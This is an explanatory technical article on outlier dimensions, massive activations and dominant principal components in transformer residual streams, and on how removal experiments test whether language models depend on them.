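# Large directions in transformer residual streams, and how to test whether a model needs them

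## What the large directions are and what it means for a model to need them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It revises these vectors step by step to predict the next token. In most trained transformers, the vector's values along a few directions are far larger than the rest, sometimes thousands of times larger. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) gave an early account of these directions, and researchers still disagree about how much a model relies on them. The usual test is to remove the large values and measure how much worse the model gets. What the result means depends on how one removes them and which kind of reliance one means.

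### The residual stream

Researchers call the vector that a transformer keeps for each token the residual stream. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight mid-sized models whose vectors hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. The model looks up a starting vector for the token and sends it through a stack of blocks of two alternating kinds. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while a feed-forward block works on each token by itself. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that turns up often in this literature, has 64 blocks. No block overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

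$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is the block's computation. (An attention block also takes in the normalized vectors of earlier tokens, which this shorthand leaves out.) Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, unroll the same formula from the first block onward, which makes it plain that the stream is a running sum:

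$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j))$$

Whatever an early block adds therefore stays in place for every later block, unless some block adds its opposite.

The arrangement has the name "pre-norm" because a normalization step, in most recent models RMSNorm, comes before each block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

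where $d$ is the number of entries. (Real models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, which one can fold into the weights that follow.) Since every entry gets the same divisor, one huge entry shrinks all the others. Take a vector of 4,096 entries, each of size 0.2. They come out of RMSNorm at size 1. Now set a single entry to 2,000. The root-mean-square size rises to about 31, and the remaining entries come out at about 0.006.

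After the last block the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a matrix, which gives a score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy measures how good these probabilities are. It is the average, over a text of $T$ tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

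Cross-entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a cross-entropy of about 10.4 nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, $e^L$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A perplexity of 5.47 corresponds to 1.70 nats.

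### Dimensions and directions

A dimension is one coordinate of the residual stream vector $h$, such as its 1,415th entry. A direction is any unit vector $v$, and the size of $h$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot h$. Almost every direction mixes all $d$ dimensions. The entries of a random direction have a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64 when $d = 4{,}096$.

The architecture should give the coordinates no special role. Every block takes its input from the stream and returns its output through a full matrix, so rotating the stream and the matrices together gives the same model in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model of 200 million parameters, and its loss of about 3.02 nats hardly changed. But in the model as trained, a typical layer had outlying values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.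 They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats coordinates differently from other directions.

Their next experiment shows why the distinction between dimension and direction matters. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and the outlying coordinates disappeared from the stream. But the extreme values reappeared when they looked at the same activations in the coordinates in which the blocks compute. The large directions were evidently still there but no longer lined up with single coordinates of the stream, so inspecting it one dimension at a time would have missed them.

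Principal component analysis (PCA) finds large directions however they lie. One collects the vectors at some layer over many tokens, subtracts their average, and looks for the unit vector along which they spread the most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(v \cdot h)$$

The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most. PC2 is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to PC1, and so on. In ordinary data, the variance falls off gradually over many components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that PC1 alone held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. However, a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that intervening on a component with little variance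 can still have a large effect.

### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension is one whose values are consistently far larger than those of the others, though exact definitions vary. Macocco and colleagues ran 50,000 fragments of text through each model, ranked all the absolute values in the last layer, and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. By that rule, each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues, working with older models, instead looked for extreme weights in the normalization step.

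A massive activation is a single number at one token and in one dimension. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, at most four of some 40,000 values meet this definition. They lie in dimensions 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and the largest is about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations occur at very few tokens, whereas an outlier dimension has large values at most tokens. The two are easy to confuse because both involve large values in fixed dimensions. Using an established criterion, Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them contained massive activations.

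Attention sinks are defined by attention weight rather than activation size. For each token, every attention head (one of several units working in parallel in an attention block) divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of this weight whatever its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest layers. Attention sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens.

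### Sparse features and the scaffold claim

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

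The first step turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$ (16,384 or 32,768 entries in some experiments) in which nearly all entries should be zero. The function $\sigma$ keeps entries from going negative. The second step adds up the dictionary directions, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. Training keeps both the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the number of active entries small. Researchers hope that each sparse feature, meaning each dictionary entry, will stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

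Some SAE latents, however, are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are an artifact of how SAEs learn, they removed the subspace those latents span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect, which suggests that the density is already in the residual stream.

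Deng, Jin and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (June 2026). They argue that activations contain a dense part, which they call a computational scaffold, that is confined to a few directions and identifiable with the top principal components and outlier dimensions. Based on removal experiments at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they argue that this part is causally necessary to the model and that sparse dictionaries represent it inefficiently.

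### Three meanings of "necessary"

"Causally necessary" can mean at least three things, and a component may be necessary in one sense but not in another. We write the activation as $h = c + r$, where $c$ is the component under test and $r$ is everything else, and $L(x)$ for the cross-entropy when the model continues from the vector $x$.

Dependence on presence means that the trained model fails when the component is absent, so $L(r)$ is far above $L(c + r)$. Setting the component to zero measures this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the parts of language models that carry out particular tasks, calls this "necessity", with the proviso that zero is an arbitrary value and may not be neutral for the model.

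Dependence on variation means that the trained model fails when the component is the same for every input. The test is to replace $c$ with its average $\bar{c}$ and check whether $L(\bar{c} + r)$ is much higher than $L(c + r)$. A 2018 paper on image recognition, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, similarly defines removing a direction's influence as making its value independent of the input. The choice of fixed value mattered in those networks too, where zero did less harm than the average.

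A model needs a component in training if training cannot produce an equally good model without a component of that kind. Editing a finished model cannot establish this, because the claim is about models that have not been trained yet.

A model can need a component to be present without needing any information from it, as when the component has the same value on every input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) explains what can go wrong with zeroing by using the example of an early block that adds 100 to one dimension at every token of every text. This constant carries no information about the text and acts as a bias, like the $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. But the later weights were trained with the 100 in place, and one block might subtract 100 and pass on the remainder. If the constant is zeroed, that block's output is always wrong by 100, and the model may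 produce gibberish. Replacing the constant with its average would change nothing, because its average is 100.

Massive activations are close to such constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest one in Llama 2 7B over 100 texts and found a mean of about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When they set the model's four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no damage. Setting the four activations to their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations, but as far as these measures can detect, fixed values work as well as the varying ones.

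Massive activations are nearly constant from one text to the next, but they vary enormously between tokens because they are huge at the first token and absent at most others. PCA picks up this variation between tokens even though it subtracts the average first. PC1 can therefore have high variance while carrying almost no information about what the text says.

Models also don't always depend on the presence of their very large activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wide range of models. Zeroing the activations raised the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B from 8.05 to 101.73, and setting them to their averages instead brought it back to 8.05. In Microsoft's Phi-4, zeroing raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23, though the activations met the same definition of massive. The researchers found no clear way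 to predict whether zeroing would be harmless or ruinous.

These results also show that zeroing a component is not enough to tell whether the model depends on its constant part or its variation, because zeroing removes both. A second run that replaces the component with its average can separate them, because it removes only the variation. But a high loss in that run might not mean that the model needs the variation, since the average may be a value the component never takes.

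Different experiments test whether a model needs outliers during training. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT, a 2018 model from Google, after adapting it to a sentence-similarity task, and its score fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled the same dimensions before adapting the model, the score fell by only 1.6 points. A little further training was enough to compensate for the missing dimensions, though this is a weaker test than training a model from scratch without outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did train from scratch, and found that an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 while perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers serve to rescale the rest of the vector, and that removing normalization eliminates them but also harms performance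 or stability, unless the designer supplies another means of rescaling. The two papers are compatible, because a model may need the rescaling without needing huge values to do it.

### Why the answer matters

Much interpretability research explains a model's behavior by listing the sparse features active on a text and working out what each contributes. If much of what the model relies on lies in a few dense directions, such an explanation will leave it out or describe it badly, and the usual quality scores may not reveal the problem. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component (PC1). The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Each training run also rebuilt PC1 from a different set of features. In GPT-2, about 47 of the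 50 features whose removal hurt the model most had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Sparse dictionaries represent the large directions least well, and how much an explanation loses as a result depends on what the model needs from those directions. If the model needs only their presence, adding them back as a fixed vector loses little, because a constant cannot explain why the model treats two texts differently. If the model depends on their variation, the dictionary poorly represents some of the information that distinguishes one text from another. Deng and colleagues describe their scaffold as both semantically informative and causally important. A constant cannot be semantically informative, so their thesis requires a component that varies with the text. Damage from zeroing the directions alone would not show this variation.

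## Finding the directions, and how the choice of tokens changes them

PCA always returns a first component, but its direction and share of the variance depend on the layer and the tokens included. In GPT-2, the first component holds 97% of the variance when the data include the first token of each text, and 4% when they don't. A claim that a model needs its top principal components is therefore incomplete without the layer and tokens used to compute them.

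### From activations to variance shares

The first step is to choose a layer (an attention block and its feed-forward block) and a point at which to read the residual stream. Delisle and Tan read it at the output of the middle layer, before the next normalization. Normalization gives all tokens' vectors about the same length, so afterward no token can stand out by the length of its vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open research model, PC1 accounted for 64% of the variance at the output of the last layer and 6% just after the final normalization.

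The next step is to choose the text. Delisle and Tan used paragraphs from Wikipedia, each as a separate sequence cut off at 128 tokens. The analysis has to exclude padding, the filler that brings sequences in a batch to equal length. It can include or exclude the first token and the special start marker that many models expect before a text. Delisle and Tan kept both in their main experiments.

With $N$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$ in hand, one subtracts their mean and computes the covariance matrix:

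$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top$$

The entry of $C$ in row $j$ and column $k$ measures how dimensions $j$ and $k$ vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the unit vectors that $C$ stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its eigenvector $v_k$, so sorting by eigenvalue gives PC1, PC2 and so on. What one reports is each component's share of the total:

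$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Delisle and Tan computed the mean over five million activations and the covariance over 50,000, both in double precision. This is prudent because an entry of 2,000 adds four million to a sum of squares, while a typical entry of 0.2 adds 0.04.

Without the mean subtraction, the same calculation ranks directions by average squared size instead of variance, and the mean direction can rank first. PC1 and the mean may point in nearly the same direction. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, the cosine between them was 0.95. Some tokens having enormous values along a single direction would explain this, since those tokens would both create the variance and shift the mean toward that direction.

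### One large token in 128

A toy sequence shows how little it takes to produce a dominant component. Suppose that the first of 128 tokens has a coefficient of 3,000 along some direction $v$, that the other 127 have a coefficient of 0, and that the variance in all other directions adds up to 2,000. The variance along $v$ is the average square minus the square of the average:

$$\frac{3000^2}{128} - \left(\frac{3000}{128}\right)^2 \approx 69{,}763$$

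$v$ accounts for 69,763 of the total variance of 71,763, or about 97%. Without the first token, the remaining tokens all have a coefficient of 0 along $v$, so $v$ accounts for none of the variance and PC1 becomes a direction perpendicular to it.

Suppose instead that a period in the middle of the sequence also has a coefficient of 3,000. Dropping the first token leaves one large value among 127 tokens, and $v$'s share is still 97%. Dropping the first position tests whether the large values occur only there. If they also occur elsewhere, the component may still come from a handful of tokens.

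The share of $v$ also depends on sequence length. With one large token in a sequence of 2,048 and everything else the same, the share is about 69%, because one large token counts for less among so many others.

### Dropping tokens in real models

Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 on different sets of tokens from up to 128 sequences. These are its shares of the variance, in percent, at the middle layer with sequences of at most 128 tokens:

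| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

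GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, run in the usual way, behave like the toy sequence with one large token. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in GPT-2 only at the starting token. They found them at more positions in some other models, including Mixtral-8x7B, where they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". In Qwen-2.5-7B and the two Pythia models, some later tokens must also have large values, because PC1 keeps nearly all of its share when the first position is excluded.

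In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of excluding the first position depends on whether the input has a start marker. The exclusion lowers PC1's share to 3% when the marker is present but leaves it at 91% when the marker is absent, so in the second case later tokens have the large values.

In Gemma-2-2B, the large directions depend almost entirely on the start marker. Without it, no direction holds more than 9% of the variance. When the marker was present, dropping the first position lowered the largest direction's share by only ten points, and in a run with sequences of up to 512 tokens it didn't lower it at all. One likely explanation is that shorter texts were padded at the front, so the first position in the array held padding and the marker came later. It is safer to exclude a marker by its identity than by its position. Deng and colleagues used the same model in their scaffold experiments. If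 their principal components come from data that include the marker, PC1 may mostly separate the marker from ordinary text.

One can also exclude vectors by length, wherever they occur. Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen3-8B-Base, with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At layer 18, each cut-off removed about one token in 128, and PC1's share fell from 99.1% to 2.5%. At layer 30, cut-offs of 5 and 10 reduced it from 75% to 8%, but a cut-off of 20 removed no tokens. Readers therefore can't tell which PC1 a paper studied if they know only that extreme activations were filtered out.

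Longer texts dilute rare values, as in the toy example. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% for text in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% for chunks of 512, and 33% for continuous contexts of 2,049. In the experiment behind the table, raising the token limit from 128 to 512 changed the same model's PC1 share by only about one percentage point, presumably because few of the paragraphs were longer than 128 tokens.

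### From layer to layer

The large component does not exist at the start of the network. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance through the twelve layers of Pythia-160M, numbered from 0. It was 5% in the starting vectors, 10% after layer 0, 21% after layer 1 and 59% after layer 2, then stayed between 91% and 93% from layer 3 to layer 7. It fell to 78% at layer 9 and 45% at layer 10 before rising to 64% at the last layer.

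They ran the same text through three copies of the model with random weights. PC1's share of the variance stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer, so neither the architecture nor the text produces the concentration without training. In the trained model, PC2 held less than 1% of the variance from layer 3 to layer 7, so if Pythia-160M has a scaffold of several dimensions, variance alone would reveal only the first.

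The decline at the end can be much steeper. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the final layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, where massive activations appear within a single layer, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end. The effect of removing a direction at one layer may therefore be a poor guide to the effect at another.

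### Criteria for single dimensions

Researchers also look for large values one coordinate at a time, using different definitions. The established criterion mentioned earlier comes from Dettmers and colleagues (2022). As Sun, Chen and colleagues apply it, a dimension is an outlier if its absolute value exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. Elhage and colleagues applied the same threshold much more loosely, counting every dimension that exceeded 6 even once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

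Activations grow along the network and differ in scale between models, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. The median-based rule of Macocco and colleagues avoids this problem by ranking values within each layer. A dimension qualifies if at least half of its values are in the top 1% of its layer, so at most 2% of the dimensions can qualify. Most of the outlier dimensions they found in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of outlier dimensions is also specific to a layer.

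The rule for massive activations (above 100 and about 1,000 times the median) applies to single values, so the number found changes with the text. In Llama 2 7B, that number drops from four to two if the text has no period or line break. The median-based rule would miss a dimension that is very large at only one token in a hundred, while PCA could rank it first.

Large directions can also be checked using the weights alone, without running the model on any text. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions of the stream to which attention matrices give weights more than four standard deviations above the average. In Llama 2 7B, dimension 2,533 stood out in all 32 layers in the matrices that compute what each token attends to. It is one of the two dimensions in which Sun, Chen and colleagues found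 massive activations.

Even one large dimension can distort a standard measure of similarity between vectors, the cosine:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Two token vectors can have a cosine similarity near 1 just because they share one large value. For example, if each vector has 4,096 entries, with a value of 100 in the same dimension and unrelated values of size 0.2 in the others, the shared value contributes 10,000 to the dot product and the other contributions roughly cancel. The cosine is then about 0.98. Timkey and van Schijndel reported this effect in 2021. Delisle and Tan summarize it by saying that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between the vectors of tokens in context.

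### Why outlier dimensions depend on the coordinates

If a rotation $R$ turns every vector $h$ into $Rh$, the covariance $C$ becomes $RCR^\top$, which has eigenvectors $Rv_k$ and the same eigenvalues as $C$. The principal components therefore rotate with the data, and each keeps its share of the variance.

Rotating the basis can remove outlier dimensions. For example, suppose a vector of 4,096 entries has a single large value of 2,000. Rotating the vector so that the large coordinate's axis lands on the diagonal $(1, \dots, 1)/64$ spreads that value across all 4,096 entries, at about 31 each. None exceeds 100, so none meets the definition of a massive activation, although the vector's length is unchanged.

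*PrismQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, describes how to rotate an entire model in this way. The method first merges the learned scales in RMSNorm into the matrices that follow. It then replaces each matrix $A$ that takes input from the stream with $AR^\top$ and each matrix $B$ that writes to it with $RB$, and changes the input and output tables to match. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and each block's computation is unchanged. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used a rotation of this kind to remove the outliers from the stream without changing the output. Without the outliers, they could run a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 4-bit numbers, which raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

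If any rotation would do, it is odd that training so often puts the large values in single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in 2023 using kurtosis, a measure of how far a few entries stand out from the rest:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average entry. The entries of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single huge entry has a kurtosis close to $d$. The trained model's activations had kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3.

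They then considered several possible causes. Normalization was one, because its learned scales act on each coordinate separately, but the outliers persisted when they gave the whole vector a single scale. Rounding error was another, but the rotated model's loss was nearly unchanged, which is evidence against it. They also trained a model in which every connection between a block and the stream had its own rotation. Only slight traces of the extreme values remained, which suggests that the layers build up outliers jointly by working in the same coordinates. The main remaining candidate was Adam.

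Later work supports the suspicion about Adam and extends it to RMSProp. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyzes a simple model, a product of two matrices, and shows that plain gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo respect its rotational symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not. Caples and Neuhaus had followed up the Adam hypothesis in 2024. That same year, Kaul, Ma and colleagues tested it in *From Attention to Activation* by training versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and between 3 and 5 with stochastic gradient descent. They also wrote a variant of Adam that scales its updates in randomly rotated coordinates, which gave a kurtosis of 3.0 and almost the same perplexity as Adam.

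The rotated version of Adam worked only in combination with a single scale in the normalization and a modified softmax. Softmax is the function that turns attention scores into weights, and the modified version allowed a head's weights to add up to less than 1. Kurtosis rose to 381 when Kaul and colleagues brought back separate scales for each coordinate, and to 323 when they used the ordinary softmax. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found something similar at 1.4 billion parameters. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. Replacing Adam with Muon everywhere except in the embeddings (the table of starting vectors) lowered it only from 1,819 to 1,575. Adding single-scale normalization and an extra matrix to mix the embeddings' coordinates lowered it to 0.04.

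These results weaken the 2023 elimination argument. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization because outliers persisted without its separate scales, but that model was still trained with Adam. If either one alone is enough to align large values with coordinates, removing them one at a time will wrongly rule out both. The effect of softmax is harder to explain, since it acts on attention scores and not on the coordinates of the stream.

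Low kurtosis also doesn't prove that a model lacks large directions, because a large direction spread over many coordinates can produce low kurtosis too. In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, the rotated optimizer reduced the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. Spreading alone could explain this drop, since randomly rotating a single value of 432 in 768 dimensions gives entries with a typical size of 16 and a maximum of about 50. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, where they also changed the softmax, the largest value at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182, a much larger drop than spreading alone would produce. Variance shares from PCA would directly show whether a model lacks large directions or has them spread over many coordinates.

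The coordinates are also special for reasons beyond the outliers that training happens to leave there. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all twelve pairs of models. A rotation fitted for this purpose gave a higher correlation than the models' own coordinates, so looking at one dimension at a time is meaningful but not optimal.

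### Comparing two sets of directions

Deng and colleagues describe their scaffold in terms of both top principal components and outlier dimensions. Whether these amount to the same thing is a question about two subspaces, and principal angles answer it. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $V$ the same for the other. The cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$ are the singular values of $U^\top V$:

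$$U^\top V = P \,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \cos\theta_2, \dots)\, Q^\top$$

The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the angle between their two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the remaining directions in one subspace are perpendicular to those in the other. If PC1 has an entry of 0.8 in one dimension, 0.6 in another and 0 elsewhere, it makes an angle of 37° with the first dimension but 0° with the plane of the two, because it lies in that plane.

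The average squared cosine summarizes the overlap in one number. Two random sets of 20 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would have an average squared cosine of about 0.009, so even 0.2 would be far above chance.

Principal angles ignore how much the activations vary along each direction. The share of energy contained in a subspace takes that into account:

$$E(U) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top C U)}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}$$

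Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, so $E(U)$ is the fraction of the total variance that lies in the subspace. A dominant direction can make this number nearly useless for comparing subspaces. In the toy sequence, $v$ together with nine random directions contains at least 97% of the variance. So does $v$ together with the next nine principal components, although in a space of thousands of dimensions nine of the ten principal angles between these subspaces would be close to 90°. Conversely, two subspaces can share nine directions out of ten and differ in the one that contains nearly all the variance. Reporting the angles, the energy, and the energy without PC1 helps guard against treating either pair of subspaces as equivalent.

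Qwen-2.5-7B has a PC1 share of 99.9% with the first position and 99.7% without it, but PC1 could still be a different direction in each case. The angle between the two components would show whether it is, so any comparison of token sets should include this check too.

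## What writes the large values and what they do

A rise in loss after zeroing a direction doesn't show what the direction does. Researchers have proposed that large values give attention a fixed default token, that they set the scale of everything else in the vector, and that they make common words more likely at the output. These proposals imply different results for a removal test, such as whether replacing the true value with an average would work as well as keeping it. The first proposal concerns massive activations, whose origin researchers now understand fairly well.

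### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest entries of the residual stream from block to block in several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 writes the massive values in a single step, and block 62 writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the total back to a normal range. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the early values stay almost unchanged through the middle of the network.

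Blocks 4 and 14 are both feed-forward blocks. In these models, such a block multiplies two projections of its normalized input $x = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$:

$$F(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Suppose for now that it changes nothing, which is roughly true of tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the $j$-th rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, and let $w_{kj}$ be the entry of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ that connects the block's $j$-th inner unit to dimension $k$ of the stream. The output in dimension $k$ is then a quadratic form:

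$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_j w_{kj}\,(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_{kj}\,(g_j u_j^\top + u_j g_j^\top)$$

In the few dimensions that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so only its eigenvector $s$ matters. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, and therefore

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

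where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, which gives an output of about $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ gets $d$ times as much, or 4,096 times in Llama 2 7B.

The massive dimensions all have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together, and the ratio between two of them stays close to $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for every token. In Llama 2 7B, matrices of this unusual size occur only in the blocks that write or cancel the massive values, so you can identify these blocks from the weights alone.

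A token still has to point along $s$, and almost any token does in the first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in that position, and massive activations developed for 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B and 99.93% of tokens in Qwen3 8B. The first token has nothing before it, so every attention head puts all its weight on that token, and the attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix that turns the token toward $s$. Something similar happens to periods and line breaks, because many heads in the early layers attend from these tokens to themselves regardless of the context.

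The quadratic amplifier is efficient, but a model can produce large values without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the block described above and 3,369 with an older design that doesn't multiply two projections. It was 688 with a linear block and 637 when attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks. In the linear and attention-only models, the values built up over several layers.

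### One direction, one layer or one channel

Two other papers describe the same event differently. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to the combined effect of the normalization and the feed-forward block in one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. That layer's RMSNorm has large learned scales in some dimensions, and the first token has a larger share of its size in those dimensions than other tokens do. Its vector is therefore unusually long after normalization, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. When they removed this RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. The feed-forward block therefore seems to contribute more to the massive activation than the RMSNorm does.

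Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the event to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values between −2 and 2 in every other dimension. The next four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. To test whether this coordinate was enough, they fed the block random vectors that contained a few large values. Moving the largest value into dimension 894 produced massive activations at the output, while moving it into dimension 0 or 1,742 did not.

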